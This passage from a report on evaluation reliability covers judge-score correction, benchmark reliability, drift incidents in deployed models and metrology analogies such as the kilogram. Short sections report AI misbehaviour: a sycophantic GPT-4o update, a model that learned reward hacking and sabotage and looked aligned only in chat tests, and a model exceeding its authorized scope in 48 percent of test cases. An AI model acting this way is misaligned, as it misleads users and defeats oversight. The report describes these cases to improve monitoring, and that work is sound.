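Prediction-powered inference begins with the human average and uses the judge only to refine it:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample).

The weight λ is larger when the judge's scores follow the human labels more closely. Suppose people and the judge score the same 100 answers. Both accept 52, both reject 28, the judge alone accepts 14, and the people alone accept 6. The judge also scores 5,000 other answers and accepts 68 percent of them. The best weight is then about 0.61.

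| Method | Estimated accuracy | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 answers | 68% | 0.7 points, ignoring bias |
| People alone, 100 answers | 58% | 4.9 points |
| Both combined | 59% | 4.0 points |

The judge's uncorrected estimate has by far the smallest error bar but is probably the furthest from the true value. After the correction, nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 human labels. Another 5,000 scores from the judge would make almost no difference, but 300 more labels would halve the uncertainty.

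How much the judge contributes depends on the square of its correlation with the human labels, which is 0.34 here. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when this figure is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The figures for Sunkavalli's essay judges were between 0.22 and 0.31, all below 0.4, partly because of noise in the human scores. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

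Many researchers skip the correction if their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is greatest when agreement is "almost perfect". A likely reason is that an accurate judge has little random error to hide a small bias. If the judge slightly favors one system's style, a large enough test will show a significant difference between two equally good systems.

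#### One correction for two systems

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every system, which saves on expensive human labels, can distort comparisons between systems. Suppose systems A and B are both 60 percent accurate, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge rejects 70 percent of A's wrong answers and only 50 percent of B's. The judge accepts 66 percent of A's answers overall and 74 percent of B's. Applying A's correction to both gives 60 percent for A and 73 percent for B, which widens the false difference from 8 points to 13.

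Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. The benchmark has an answer key, so the true difference in accuracy was known to be 4.8 points in Gemma's favor. The table shows Gemma's lead as estimated with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
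| Rogan–Gladen, shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate worse, and the result still looked conclusive. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but its interval excluded the true value. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems.

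Passing that check doesn't guarantee an accurate result. On the mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections are safer, but they need human labels for each system.

### What more data can reduce

More data reduces the uncertainty from a source only if it samples that source again. Running the same question ten more times gives ten new samples of the model's inconsistency but no new samples of question difficulty.

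| Source of uncertainty | What reduces it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | More runs or more questions | More human labels on the same runs |
| Choice of questions | More questions, or comparing systems on the same ones | More runs of the same questions |
| Severity of one judge | More judges, or human-scored anchors | More answers or more runs |
| Bias shared by all judges | Human labels | More judges |
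| Prompt wording | Several wordings | More answers with one wording |
| Memory and time limits | Matching limits | More tasks or more runs |
| Fit between model and harness | More harnesses | More tasks |
| Bias shared by the human labelers | A different reference | More labels from the same people |

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this limits agent leaderboards. They analyzed about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks, with a second collection of benchmarks as a check. Their measure is reliability, the share of the variance in models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. For t tasks and h harnesses it is

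reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h)),

where M is the variance between models, T reflects models doing better on some tasks than others, H reflects models doing better with some harnesses than others, and R is everything else. If M, T and H are all 1 and R is 3.3, then 50 tasks and two harnesses give a reliability of 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks raises it only to 0.67, because H/h stays at 0.5. Keeping the 50 tasks and using four harnesses raises it to 0.78.

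On the nine real benchmarks, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and adding unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. For ranking complete systems, each a model with its harness, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. A company choosing a finished product can therefore trust these rankings much more than a researcher looking for the best underlying model can. Neither can assume that the scores themselves are as reliable as the rankings, which matters if a rule depends on a fixed threshold.

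The estimates for harnesses are imprecise because most of the benchmarks used only two or three. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the agreement between harnesses about which models were best was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks raises reliability more than adding tasks to one. Hardy and colleagues project that moving from one benchmark to nine, with the same total number of tasks, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 tasks from each of the nine would reach 0.71 for about $8,100, while running all nine in full costs more than $47,000.

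## Reports from deployed models and agents

Companies that host AI models change them often, sometimes by accident, and customers may notice only that the answers seem worse. Such a change in the system being scored is called system drift. Much of the evidence about it comes from users' complaints and companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tests. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose substantially. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions but improved on questions that require several facts. Both models made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code.

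Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a model's capability differs from its behavior. A model gains its capabilities in pretraining, which takes months for the largest models, so companies don't repeat it for an update. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples, changes how the model responds to a given prompt, so a model can stop showing a capability it still has.

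The prime number result is compatible with this. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent, so a change in how the model tends to answer could lower its score sharply. The code test has a similar problem. According to *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, the researchers checked whether the code ran, but not whether it did its job. If a new version puts formatting marks around correct code, the code may fail to run. That is still a fault for a company whose software runs the model's output directly, but a better prompt might fix it.

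*ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly that year and found that its scores changed in steps. Its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58 to 48 between March and April. Performance then stayed fairly stable until another change between June and July. A laboratory whose balance reads 0.05 mg higher each year can calculate when to recalibrate it, but past scores don't show when a provider will next update a model.

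### Changes that providers missed or caught late

#### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well on stored tests of mathematics, coding, personality and other qualities. It had also done well in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday, April 27, early usage had shown the problem, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday.

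None of the release tests measured sycophancy. A fixed set of prompts, such as 100 messages in which a user describes a bad plan and asks for an opinion, would probably have revealed the change if someone had scored the answers for sycophancy. Adding more questions of the existing kinds would not have helped.

The A/B test was also weak because it used the same kind of data, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that OpenAI had added to the signals that guide training. If users reward flattery, training produces more of it, and it appears as an improvement in the test. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the change, but it had combined several updates and could not attribute the change to any one of them.

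#### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Faults in the servers and their software caused the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a wrong setting that corrupted some output, and a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips that affected how the servers chose each token.

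The routing error began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. According to Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's account, it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16 percent on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and, in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), thanked users for the detailed reports that helped it find the faults.

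Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problem occurred.

The problem would also have been hard to detect with a fixed check set, because most requests still reached the right servers. Suppose a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. The overall success rate then falls by 0.16 points at the start, when 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, and by 3.2 points at the peak. An evaluator has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that is 2.8 times its standard error. With the same variation between runs as in the 200-question example in the previous section, detecting the drop with that probability takes about 900,000 questions at the start and 2,300 at the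 peak.

Anthropic could have tested each group of servers separately. About 60 questions would then have been enough to detect the full 20-point drop in success rate on the wrong servers. Outsiders can't choose their server, but they can start a new conversation for each check question. This helps because when the first message in a conversation went to a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a simple test for unexpected characters to catch corrupted output, which sometimes included Thai or Chinese characters in English answers.

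#### Complaints without a single cause

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, drew similar complaints that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team investigated for a week and found no single large fault. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. Another fault, which made the model switch languages mid-answer, affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. The team also compared the exact tokens that had reached the model over several months. The only difference was two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance.

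Some of the change came from users, who were connecting more tools to Codex and filling the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) in more of their sessions. A company that had tracked only complaints or success rates would have attributed the whole change to the model.

#### Changes around an unchanged model

In spring 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three product changes. The dates come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The last column shows what a fixed check would have needed.

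| Change | In effect | Needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests at the product's default settings |
| After an idle hour, the product deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | A session that someone leaves for over an hour and then resumes |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to 20 | A broad set of coding tasks |

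The programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, was unaffected, so anyone who tested the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's tests of the first change showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company accepted the loss in return for faster answers until users objected. The second change passed several code reviews and automated tests because its effect appeared only in resumed sessions. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's own staff were using different builds of the product. The third change showed no visible decline in weeks of testing. Anthropic found the problem only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

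OpenAI's reports of later incidents are shorter. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) describes two faults that may have made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex for about 48 hours in May. OpenAI did not say what the faults were, so outsiders can't tell which test would have caught them.

In September the head of Codex listed three problems with the new GPT-6 Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). Some servers were misconfigured, which measurably lowered quality for a small part of the traffic. An experiment with context management, affecting roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, could make the agent stop early or reply to old messages. Some "skills", sets of instructions written for earlier models, activated too often or kept Astra from checking its own work.

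### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Providers often offer a model under a fixed version name, and customers assume that the name always refers to the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that regulators who assess a model once make the same assumption. This assumption can be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. The provider could point that name at a newer version, so the change was not necessarily a fault.

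*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* treats detecting a change in a model as a hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are the same on both dates, then looks for evidence that they differ. Possible changes include further training, replacement with a smaller model trained to imitate the original, new hidden instructions, and quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save money.

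The token-probability test from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities on request.

#### Comparing two samples of text

*You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that requires only the text of the answers. The evaluator collects answers on two dates and compares them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

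For example, an evaluator could compare the lengths of answers. In January, 40 percent of 200 answers have at most 100 words, and in June, 56 percent of 200 answers to the same prompts do. If no other length gives a bigger gap, the result is 0.16. With two samples of 200, an unchanged model produces a gap above about 0.136 only 5 percent of the time, so the model has probably changed. An evaluator who compares many features of the text needs a stricter limit.

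The method can also detect a change in the mix of models producing the text, which is useful if a provider sends some requests to a different model. It cannot detect a change that affects only a small fraction of the answers. If 0.8 percent of the answers come from a faulty server, no gap can grow by more than 0.008. At 16 percent, the gap could reach 0.16, but only if the faulty answers were completely different from the normal ones.

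Developers could share the cost of such tests by collecting text in what *You've Changed* calls community-run observatories. Anyone could then check whether a model had changed before looking for a fault in their own software.

#### From a changed model to changed behavior

An alarm from one of these tests is a reason to check the model's behavior, but that check can be imprecise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, so a customer who finds a 2-point fall after an alarm can't conclude much from it.

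The same study shows why the check has to use the product's own settings. Its author trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. Another model scored how often each copy declined resources or access that its task didn't require. The copy whose training data was 75 percent harmful declined 1.2 points less often than one trained only on good advice, which is within the noise, but the difference was 30.4 points when step-by-step reasoning was switched off.

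A company that tests its model with reasoning on, and later turns it off to save money, could therefore deploy a changed model without noticing the change. Lowering the effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, is probably less risky in this respect, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the difference. The study covers two small models and drift that its author caused on purpose, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

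### What monitors record over long tasks

A chatbot's answer is one piece of text, but an agent may search files, run programs and edit documents for hours. A log of these steps can show a change in how the agent works before its results get worse.

Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of Claude Code during the 2026 complaints. It covered 6,852 session files, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning, according to InfoQ. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before changing code toward editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These findings fit the causes Anthropic later named, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. Because the sessions were ordinary work, changes in the tasks could also explain some of the shift.

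OpenAI modeled how Codex user retention varied from hour to hour with the model, software version, operating system, hardware and other features of the requests. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. The records helped because they linked each complaint to the conditions at the time, much as a laboratory records the room temperature with each weighing.

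#### An agent can change during one session

When a Codex session nearly fills the context window, the model writes a summary, clears the conversation and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. In OpenAI's tests, performance fell as compactions accumulated in a session. An agent can therefore get worse over a long session even though its model stays the same, and a five-minute check task will not detect this.

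A chat test cannot replace an agent test either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that learned to cheat on its rewards while training on coding tasks. The model also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it appeared aligned in chat evaluations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

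#### What NIST has published

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after release. NIST published the results in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. Spoiled Lunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists the six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

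The report lists gaps, barriers and open questions for further research. It records repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring, so a company still has to work out for itself how often to test its agent. The incidents above also fall into more than one of NIST's categories. For example, Anthropic's routing error was an operational fault that users noticed as a loss of functionality.

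### Why an agent's check task is hard to hold fixed

A judge's anchors are stored answers, but an agent has to redo its check task each time, using tools, websites and memories that may have changed since the last run.

| Part of the task | How to hold it fixed | What the fixed version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Keep old versions in a sealed test environment | Faults in the versions now in use |
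| Websites | Save copies of the pages | Redesigned or missing pages |
| Memory | Restore the same saved memory before each run | Errors that have built up during real work |
| Session | Replay the same start, pauses and length | Problems in longer or interrupted sessions |
| Instructions | Freeze the system prompt and skills | Instructions that no longer suit the model |

An agent that remembers the last check may repeat its solution, so its results could improve without any change in ability. Restoring a saved memory prevents this, but the check then doesn't test the memory the agent uses every day. The company can run the task once with the saved memory and once with a copy of the current one. If only the second run fails, the current memory is the likely cause.

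Comparing a new model with an older one using frozen instructions may underrate the new model. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to suit each new model before release, and the Astra incident showed that skills written for an older model can make a newer one work worse. If the company adjusts the instructions as well, it is comparing two complete products. Customers often care about that comparison, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model.

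#### Turning an incident into a check

A real failure can be turned into a useful check task. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

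Ten runs of such a test would almost certainly reveal a return to the old behavior. If the behavior occurs in 48 percent of runs, the chance of ten clean runs is about 0.1 percent. But an evaluator needs about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 runs.

### A check schedule for one agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent running on a hosted model to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and pays refunds of up to $200. The shop keeps 40 past requests as check tasks, each with a correct solution, and a copy of its order system in which no real money moves.

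| When | Check | Most likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | Test whether the API still serves the same model | New model or server software |
| Every morning | Run the 40 stored solutions | Changed tools or test environment |
| Every morning | Have the agent do the 40 tasks with its saved memory | Changed model, instructions or harness |
| Every week | Ten long sessions with a copy of the current memory, several compactions and a pause of over an hour | Session handling or memory |
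| Every month | People review 100 recent refunds | New kinds of requests |

If the agent normally completes 90 percent of the tasks, chance alone gives the daily success rate a standard deviation of up to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points. Limits at three standard deviations would miss a fall of less than 14 points on most days. An EWMA chart with λ = 0.2, like the one for the balance, has limits about 4.7 points from the center and would detect a lasting fall of that size after about eleven mornings on average. Limits used in practice should come from several weeks of readings, since servers and tools add variation.

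Eleven mornings is too long to wait if the agent starts paying refunds it shouldn't. The shop therefore needs a separate rule for forbidden actions, with no averaging. A full re-evaluation, with several hundred tasks and human review, starts when any of these happens:

- the shop or the provider changes the model, the reasoning setting, the instructions or a tool that can move money;
- the smoothed success rate crosses its limit while the stored solutions still work;
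- the agent pays more than $200, or pays the wrong person, in any check;
- complaints in one week exceed the usual range;
- three months pass without a full re-evaluation.

If only the hourly test raises an alarm, the shop just runs the 40 tasks an extra time, since many model changes are harmless. If a language model scores any of the checks, the shop also has it rescore its anchors before blaming the agent.

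Complaints belong on the list because users noticed most of these incidents before the providers' tests detected them. They are a poor measure of how large an incident is, since people complain more after reading that others have complained. But they cover combinations of settings, tools and pauses that no fixed test set includes.

The intervals are guesses, like the first calibration interval for a new balance. After six months, the shop can review which checks raised useful alarms and run the others less often.

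### Retired models as lost reference objects

OpenAI ended the sycophancy incident within days because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. Evaluators also need old versions to find out why performance has dropped. If a shop runs its old and new models side by side and both complete fewer tasks this month, the tools or websites have probably changed. If only the new model completes fewer, the model is the likelier cause. The old model works like the second check weight in a laboratory, and the shop can no longer make this comparison once the provider retires that model.

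Retirement has already cost Sunkavalli one of the essay judges and kept METR from rerunning some models on its new tasks.

Someone who kept GPT-4's answers from March 2023 can still score them for a quality that nobody was measuring then, such as sycophancy, but can't ask the model new questions or find out how it would have behaved as an agent with today's tools. Before a model is retired, evaluators can therefore run it alongside its successor on a wide range of tasks and keep the complete records, including tool calls and settings.

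A provider that preserves a retired model's weights (its parameters) may be able to run it again. The weights don't wear out, but they are only part of the reference object. In August 2025, server settings and a compiler changed what Claude produced even though its weights stayed the same. To restore an old model's behavior, a provider would also need the software that ran it, the settings for choosing tokens, and hardware that gives equivalent results. It could then check the restored model against answers stored before retirement.

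Outside evaluators can't do any of this unless the provider gives them access. A downloaded open-weight model is a more dependable reference, but it also needs a record of the software and hardware it runs on. It may be much weaker than the hosted models. If so, it will fail the hardest check tasks every time, and its results can't show whether those tasks have changed.

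## Reference standards that moved or were set by agreement

A stored model is useful as a reference only if it stays the same. Metrologists used a metal cylinder as a reference for 130 years, although they had no sure way to tell whether it had changed. Other fields rely on references whose values are set by agreement, or on questions from earlier tests.

### A kilogram that nobody could check

From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was by definition the mass of one cylinder, the international prototype of the kilogram. The cylinder is 90 percent platinum and 10 percent iridium, and its height and diameter are both about 39 mm. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps it near Paris in a vault that opens only with three keys, each held by a different party.

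*The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) describes how metrologists chose the international prototype kilogram from three candidates because its mass matched that of an older platinum standard. In 1939 the BIPM found that the older standard had lost about 0.43 mg in 58 years, but nobody knows how much it had lost before the match.

The BIPM also ordered 40 copies, and about 30 of them went to member countries in 1889. Each country could then trace its weights to the prototype through its own copy. Between 1899 and 1911 the BIPM rechecked 25 copies against one another, without using the prototype. One was badly damaged, but only two of the others had changed by as much as 50 micrograms (µg, thousandths of a milligram). Charles Guillaume of the BIPM predicted from these results that the definition would be stable to about 10 µg for 10,000 years.

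A more thorough comparison, from 1988 to 1992, included the prototype itself. Six of seven copies kept at the BIPM had gained mass relative to the prototype, most of them by about 50 µg in a century. Another 22 of 27 other copies had also gained mass relative to it.

#### Why the comparisons could not settle it

Comparing two cylinders gives only the difference between their masses. All three cases in this table would produce the same result.

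| Real change in the copy | Real change in the prototype | Observed gain of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| +50 µg | 0 | 50 µg |
| 0 | −50 µg | 50 µg |
| −100 µg | −150 µg | 50 µg |

Under the definition, only the first case was possible, because the prototype's mass was always exactly one kilogram. If it had lost 50 µg of material, the official mass of every other kilogram weight would have risen by 50 µg.

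Most of the copies moved in the same direction, which suggests that the prototype was the one that changed. A laboratory with several check weights would usually reason this way, but the inference assumes that the weights change independently. The copies were made of the same alloy and had similar histories, so a common cause could have affected nearly all of them. Davis notes that nobody had proposed a plausible mechanism for either a steady gain in the copies or a loss in the prototype. Nor could anyone rule out that all the cylinders were drifting together.

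In its 1993 recommendation *Monitoring the stability of the international prototype of the kilogram*, the CIPM, which supervises the BIPM, referred to the "fundamental impossibility of drawing definite conclusions" from these results. It asked laboratories to develop independent ways of monitoring the prototype, with a view to a new definition of the kilogram based on constants of nature.

The cylinders also gained mass as they got dirty. After cleaning, many gained 1 to 2 µg a month for several months, then about a tenth as much each month. The original definition had not specified how clean the prototype should be, so the committee decided that the definition referred to its mass just after cleaning and washing by the BIPM's method.

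When the BIPM next used the prototype, in 2014, cleaning removed about 17 µg from it. The differences between the prototype and its six official copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg since the previous comparison, so the earlier trend had not continued. That still didn't show which cylinders had changed in mass in the century before.

#### From a cylinder to a constant of nature

Since May 20, 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, which relates the energy of a photon to its frequency. The metal prototype that used to define the kilogram now has a measured mass with an uncertainty, like any other weight.

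Laboratories need an experiment to connect the Planck constant to a physical weight. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), from the international committee responsible for mass measurement, describes two methods. A Kibble balance compares the weight of an object with an electromagnetic force that depends on the Planck constant. In the X-ray crystal density method, researchers work out how many atoms a nearly perfect silicon sphere contains and multiply by the mass of one atom, which they calculate from the Planck constant.

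Either method can in principle detect a drift shared by all the metal cylinders, which no comparison of cylinders could do. But the experiments are far more complicated than comparing two similar weights, and their results disagreed. In 2013 CCM had set conditions for changing the definition, including at least three independent experiments with consistent results and uncertainties no larger than 50 µg per kilogram (Stock, 2015, *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*). When CCM reviewed eight results in 2017, some differed by as much as four standard uncertainties. If each country had relied on its own experiment, national kilograms could have differed by up to 70 µg.

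#### The consensus value

The CCM therefore asked laboratories to keep using a common value until their experiments agree. Every few years, each participating institute determines the mass of a weight with its own experiment and takes the weight to the BIPM, which compares it with its own working standards. The consensus value comes from the plain average of the last three comparisons.

Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, give the results in micrograms above or below the old prototype-based scale. The table also shows results from the Canadian Kibble balance and the German silicon spheres, two of the most precise experiments. The last column divides the gap between them by its standard uncertainty, assuming their errors are independent.

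| Comparison | All institutes | Canada | Germany | Gap divided by its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −18.8 | −3.4 | −39.9 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | −15.2 | +3.8 | −46.3 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | −10.7 | +9.5 | −18.5 | 1.5 |

The average of the three comparisons is −14.9 µg. The previous consensus value was −7 µg, and CCM's rules allow it to limit any one change to 5 µg. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) therefore sets the new value at −12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, effective March 1, 2026. A weight that was exactly 1 kg on the prototype's scale now has an official mass of 1 kg − 12 µg, although the weight itself has not changed.

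The consensus value fell even though the 2024 result was higher than the two before it, because the result of a 2016 pilot study dropped out of the three-result average. That result was about +13 µg, judging by the previous consensus value. Replacing it with the 2024 result of −10.7 µg lowers the average by 7.9 µg. If the next comparison repeats the 2024 result, the average will be −12.2 µg. The limit may therefore have spared laboratories from adjusting down to −15 µg and then back up.

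CCM also chose an official uncertainty of 20 µg, although the average of the three results has a standard uncertainty of only 4.7 µg. The 20 µg figure reflects what a mature experiment typically achieves, and it is large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement.

Metal cylinders are still part of this system, because the consensus value is an offset from the mass unit that the BIPM's twelve working standards maintain. Six of these are used throughout the year, three come out once a year to check those six, and three come out only once every five years. If handling wears down the standards used most, comparing them with those used less will show it. Stock and Davidson put the uncertainty from any remaining instability at 5 µg.

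A published adjustment also lets laboratories distinguish a change of scale from real drift. Suppose a national standard was certified at 1 kg + 100 µg in 2025 and at 1 kg + 98 µg in 2027. The scale moved down by 5 µg between the two certifications, so the standard has gained about 3 µg. This works only if everyone knows which scale each certificate uses, and CCM recommends that certificates name the consensus value they rely on. For most users the adjustment makes no difference. On a 100 g weight it amounts to 0.0012 mg, about 1/80 of the uncertainty of the balance at the beginning of this report.

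### Units that exist by agreement

The kilogram's consensus value approximates something that better experiments could determine more accurately, but many units in medicine have no such target. Two batches of a vaccine or hormone can contain the same mass of material but differ in effect, so laboratories measure the effect, for example by how strongly cells respond. NIBSC, the British institute that develops and distributes more than 90 percent of the World Health Organization's biological standards, points out that such tests are inherently variable. Laboratories get more consistent results if they all compare their samples with the same reference material.

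WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* describes how a material becomes a standard. Several laboratories test a candidate batch with a range of methods. An expert committee then reviews the results and assigns the batch a value where one is needed, often in International Units (IU). Custodian laboratories store and distribute the batch, mainly to national control laboratories and manufacturers.

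The number of international units (IU) assigned to the first batch of a new standard is a convention. If the committee assigns 100 IU to each ampoule (a sealed glass container), one IU is a hundredth of the activity in an ampoule, but the committee could equally have chosen 500. Doctors can still rely on the unit because a dose in IU means the same amount of activity whichever manufacturer supplies the drug.

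#### Replacing a batch

A batch eventually runs out, and the committee has to establish a new one without changing the unit. Laboratories test the old and new batches side by side to find doses that produce the same response. If 8 microliters of the new material have the same effect as 10 microliters of the old, the new material is 1.25 times as potent. If an old ampoule contains 100 IU, a new one with the same volume contains 125 IU. The committee bases the official value on results from many laboratories so that no single laboratory's method determines it.

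The ratio has to be the same at low and high doses. If the new material is 1.25 times as potent at a low dose and 1.6 times at a high one, the two materials differ in more than strength, and no single number can convert one to the other. Evaluators face a similar obstacle when two AI judges weight criteria differently.

Side-by-side testing has the same limitation as comparing cylinders. Suppose the old batch has lost 10 percent of its activity in storage, and a fresh ampoule of the new batch is as potent as the old one was at first. The new ampoule will appear 1/0.9 times as potent as the old one, so the committee will assign it 111 IU instead of 100. From then on, each unit will contain 10 percent less activity than it used to. Custodians guard against this by estimating how quickly the ampoules in cold storage are losing activity. They keep some ampoules at higher temperatures, where they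 deteriorate faster, and compare them with the cold ones.

WHO routinely replaces its biological standards. NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026) reports that the committee established 12 new or replacement standards and reagents at its April 2026 meeting. WHO numbers successive batches, so users can tell whether a result depends on the first or the second standard for a substance. An evaluator could replace an anchor set in much the same way, by having the same judges score the old and new sets together before retiring the old one.

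#### Why the reference has to behave like a patient's sample

A reference material can have a carefully assigned value and still make results from different tests less consistent. Manufacturers often purify or freeze-dry the material, which can change how a test responds to it.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the reference (100 IU) | 100 | 130 |
| Signal from a patient's sample | 50 | 55 |
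| Patient's result after calibration | 50 IU | 42 IU |

Before calibration, test B reads 10 percent higher than test A on the patient's sample. Test B responds unusually strongly to the reference, so the laboratory divides test B's signals by 1.3. This overcorrects patients' samples, and test B now reads 15 percent lower than test A. If a doctor starts treatment when a result is below 45 IU, the patient's treatment depends on which test the hospital bought.

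This reference is not commutable, because the relationship between the two tests is different for the reference than for patients' samples. Laboratories check for this by running both tests on the reference and on a range of patients' samples, then plotting one test's results against the other's. If the patients' samples fall close to a line, a commutable reference should fall close to the same line. A reference can be commutable for one pair of tests but not for another, so a new test may require a new check.

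After a consultation in September 2025, WHO noted that commutability, stability testing and the assignment of units were among the issues that led it to rewrite its guidance. WHO's *Recommendations for the preparation, characterization, establishment and use* (2026) replaced the 2004 guidance in May.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American students since 1969. On its 1986 reading test, 9- and 17-year-olds did much worse than students of the same ages two years earlier, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, quotes NAEP's director calling the result "a real mystery". Officials delayed publication by months.

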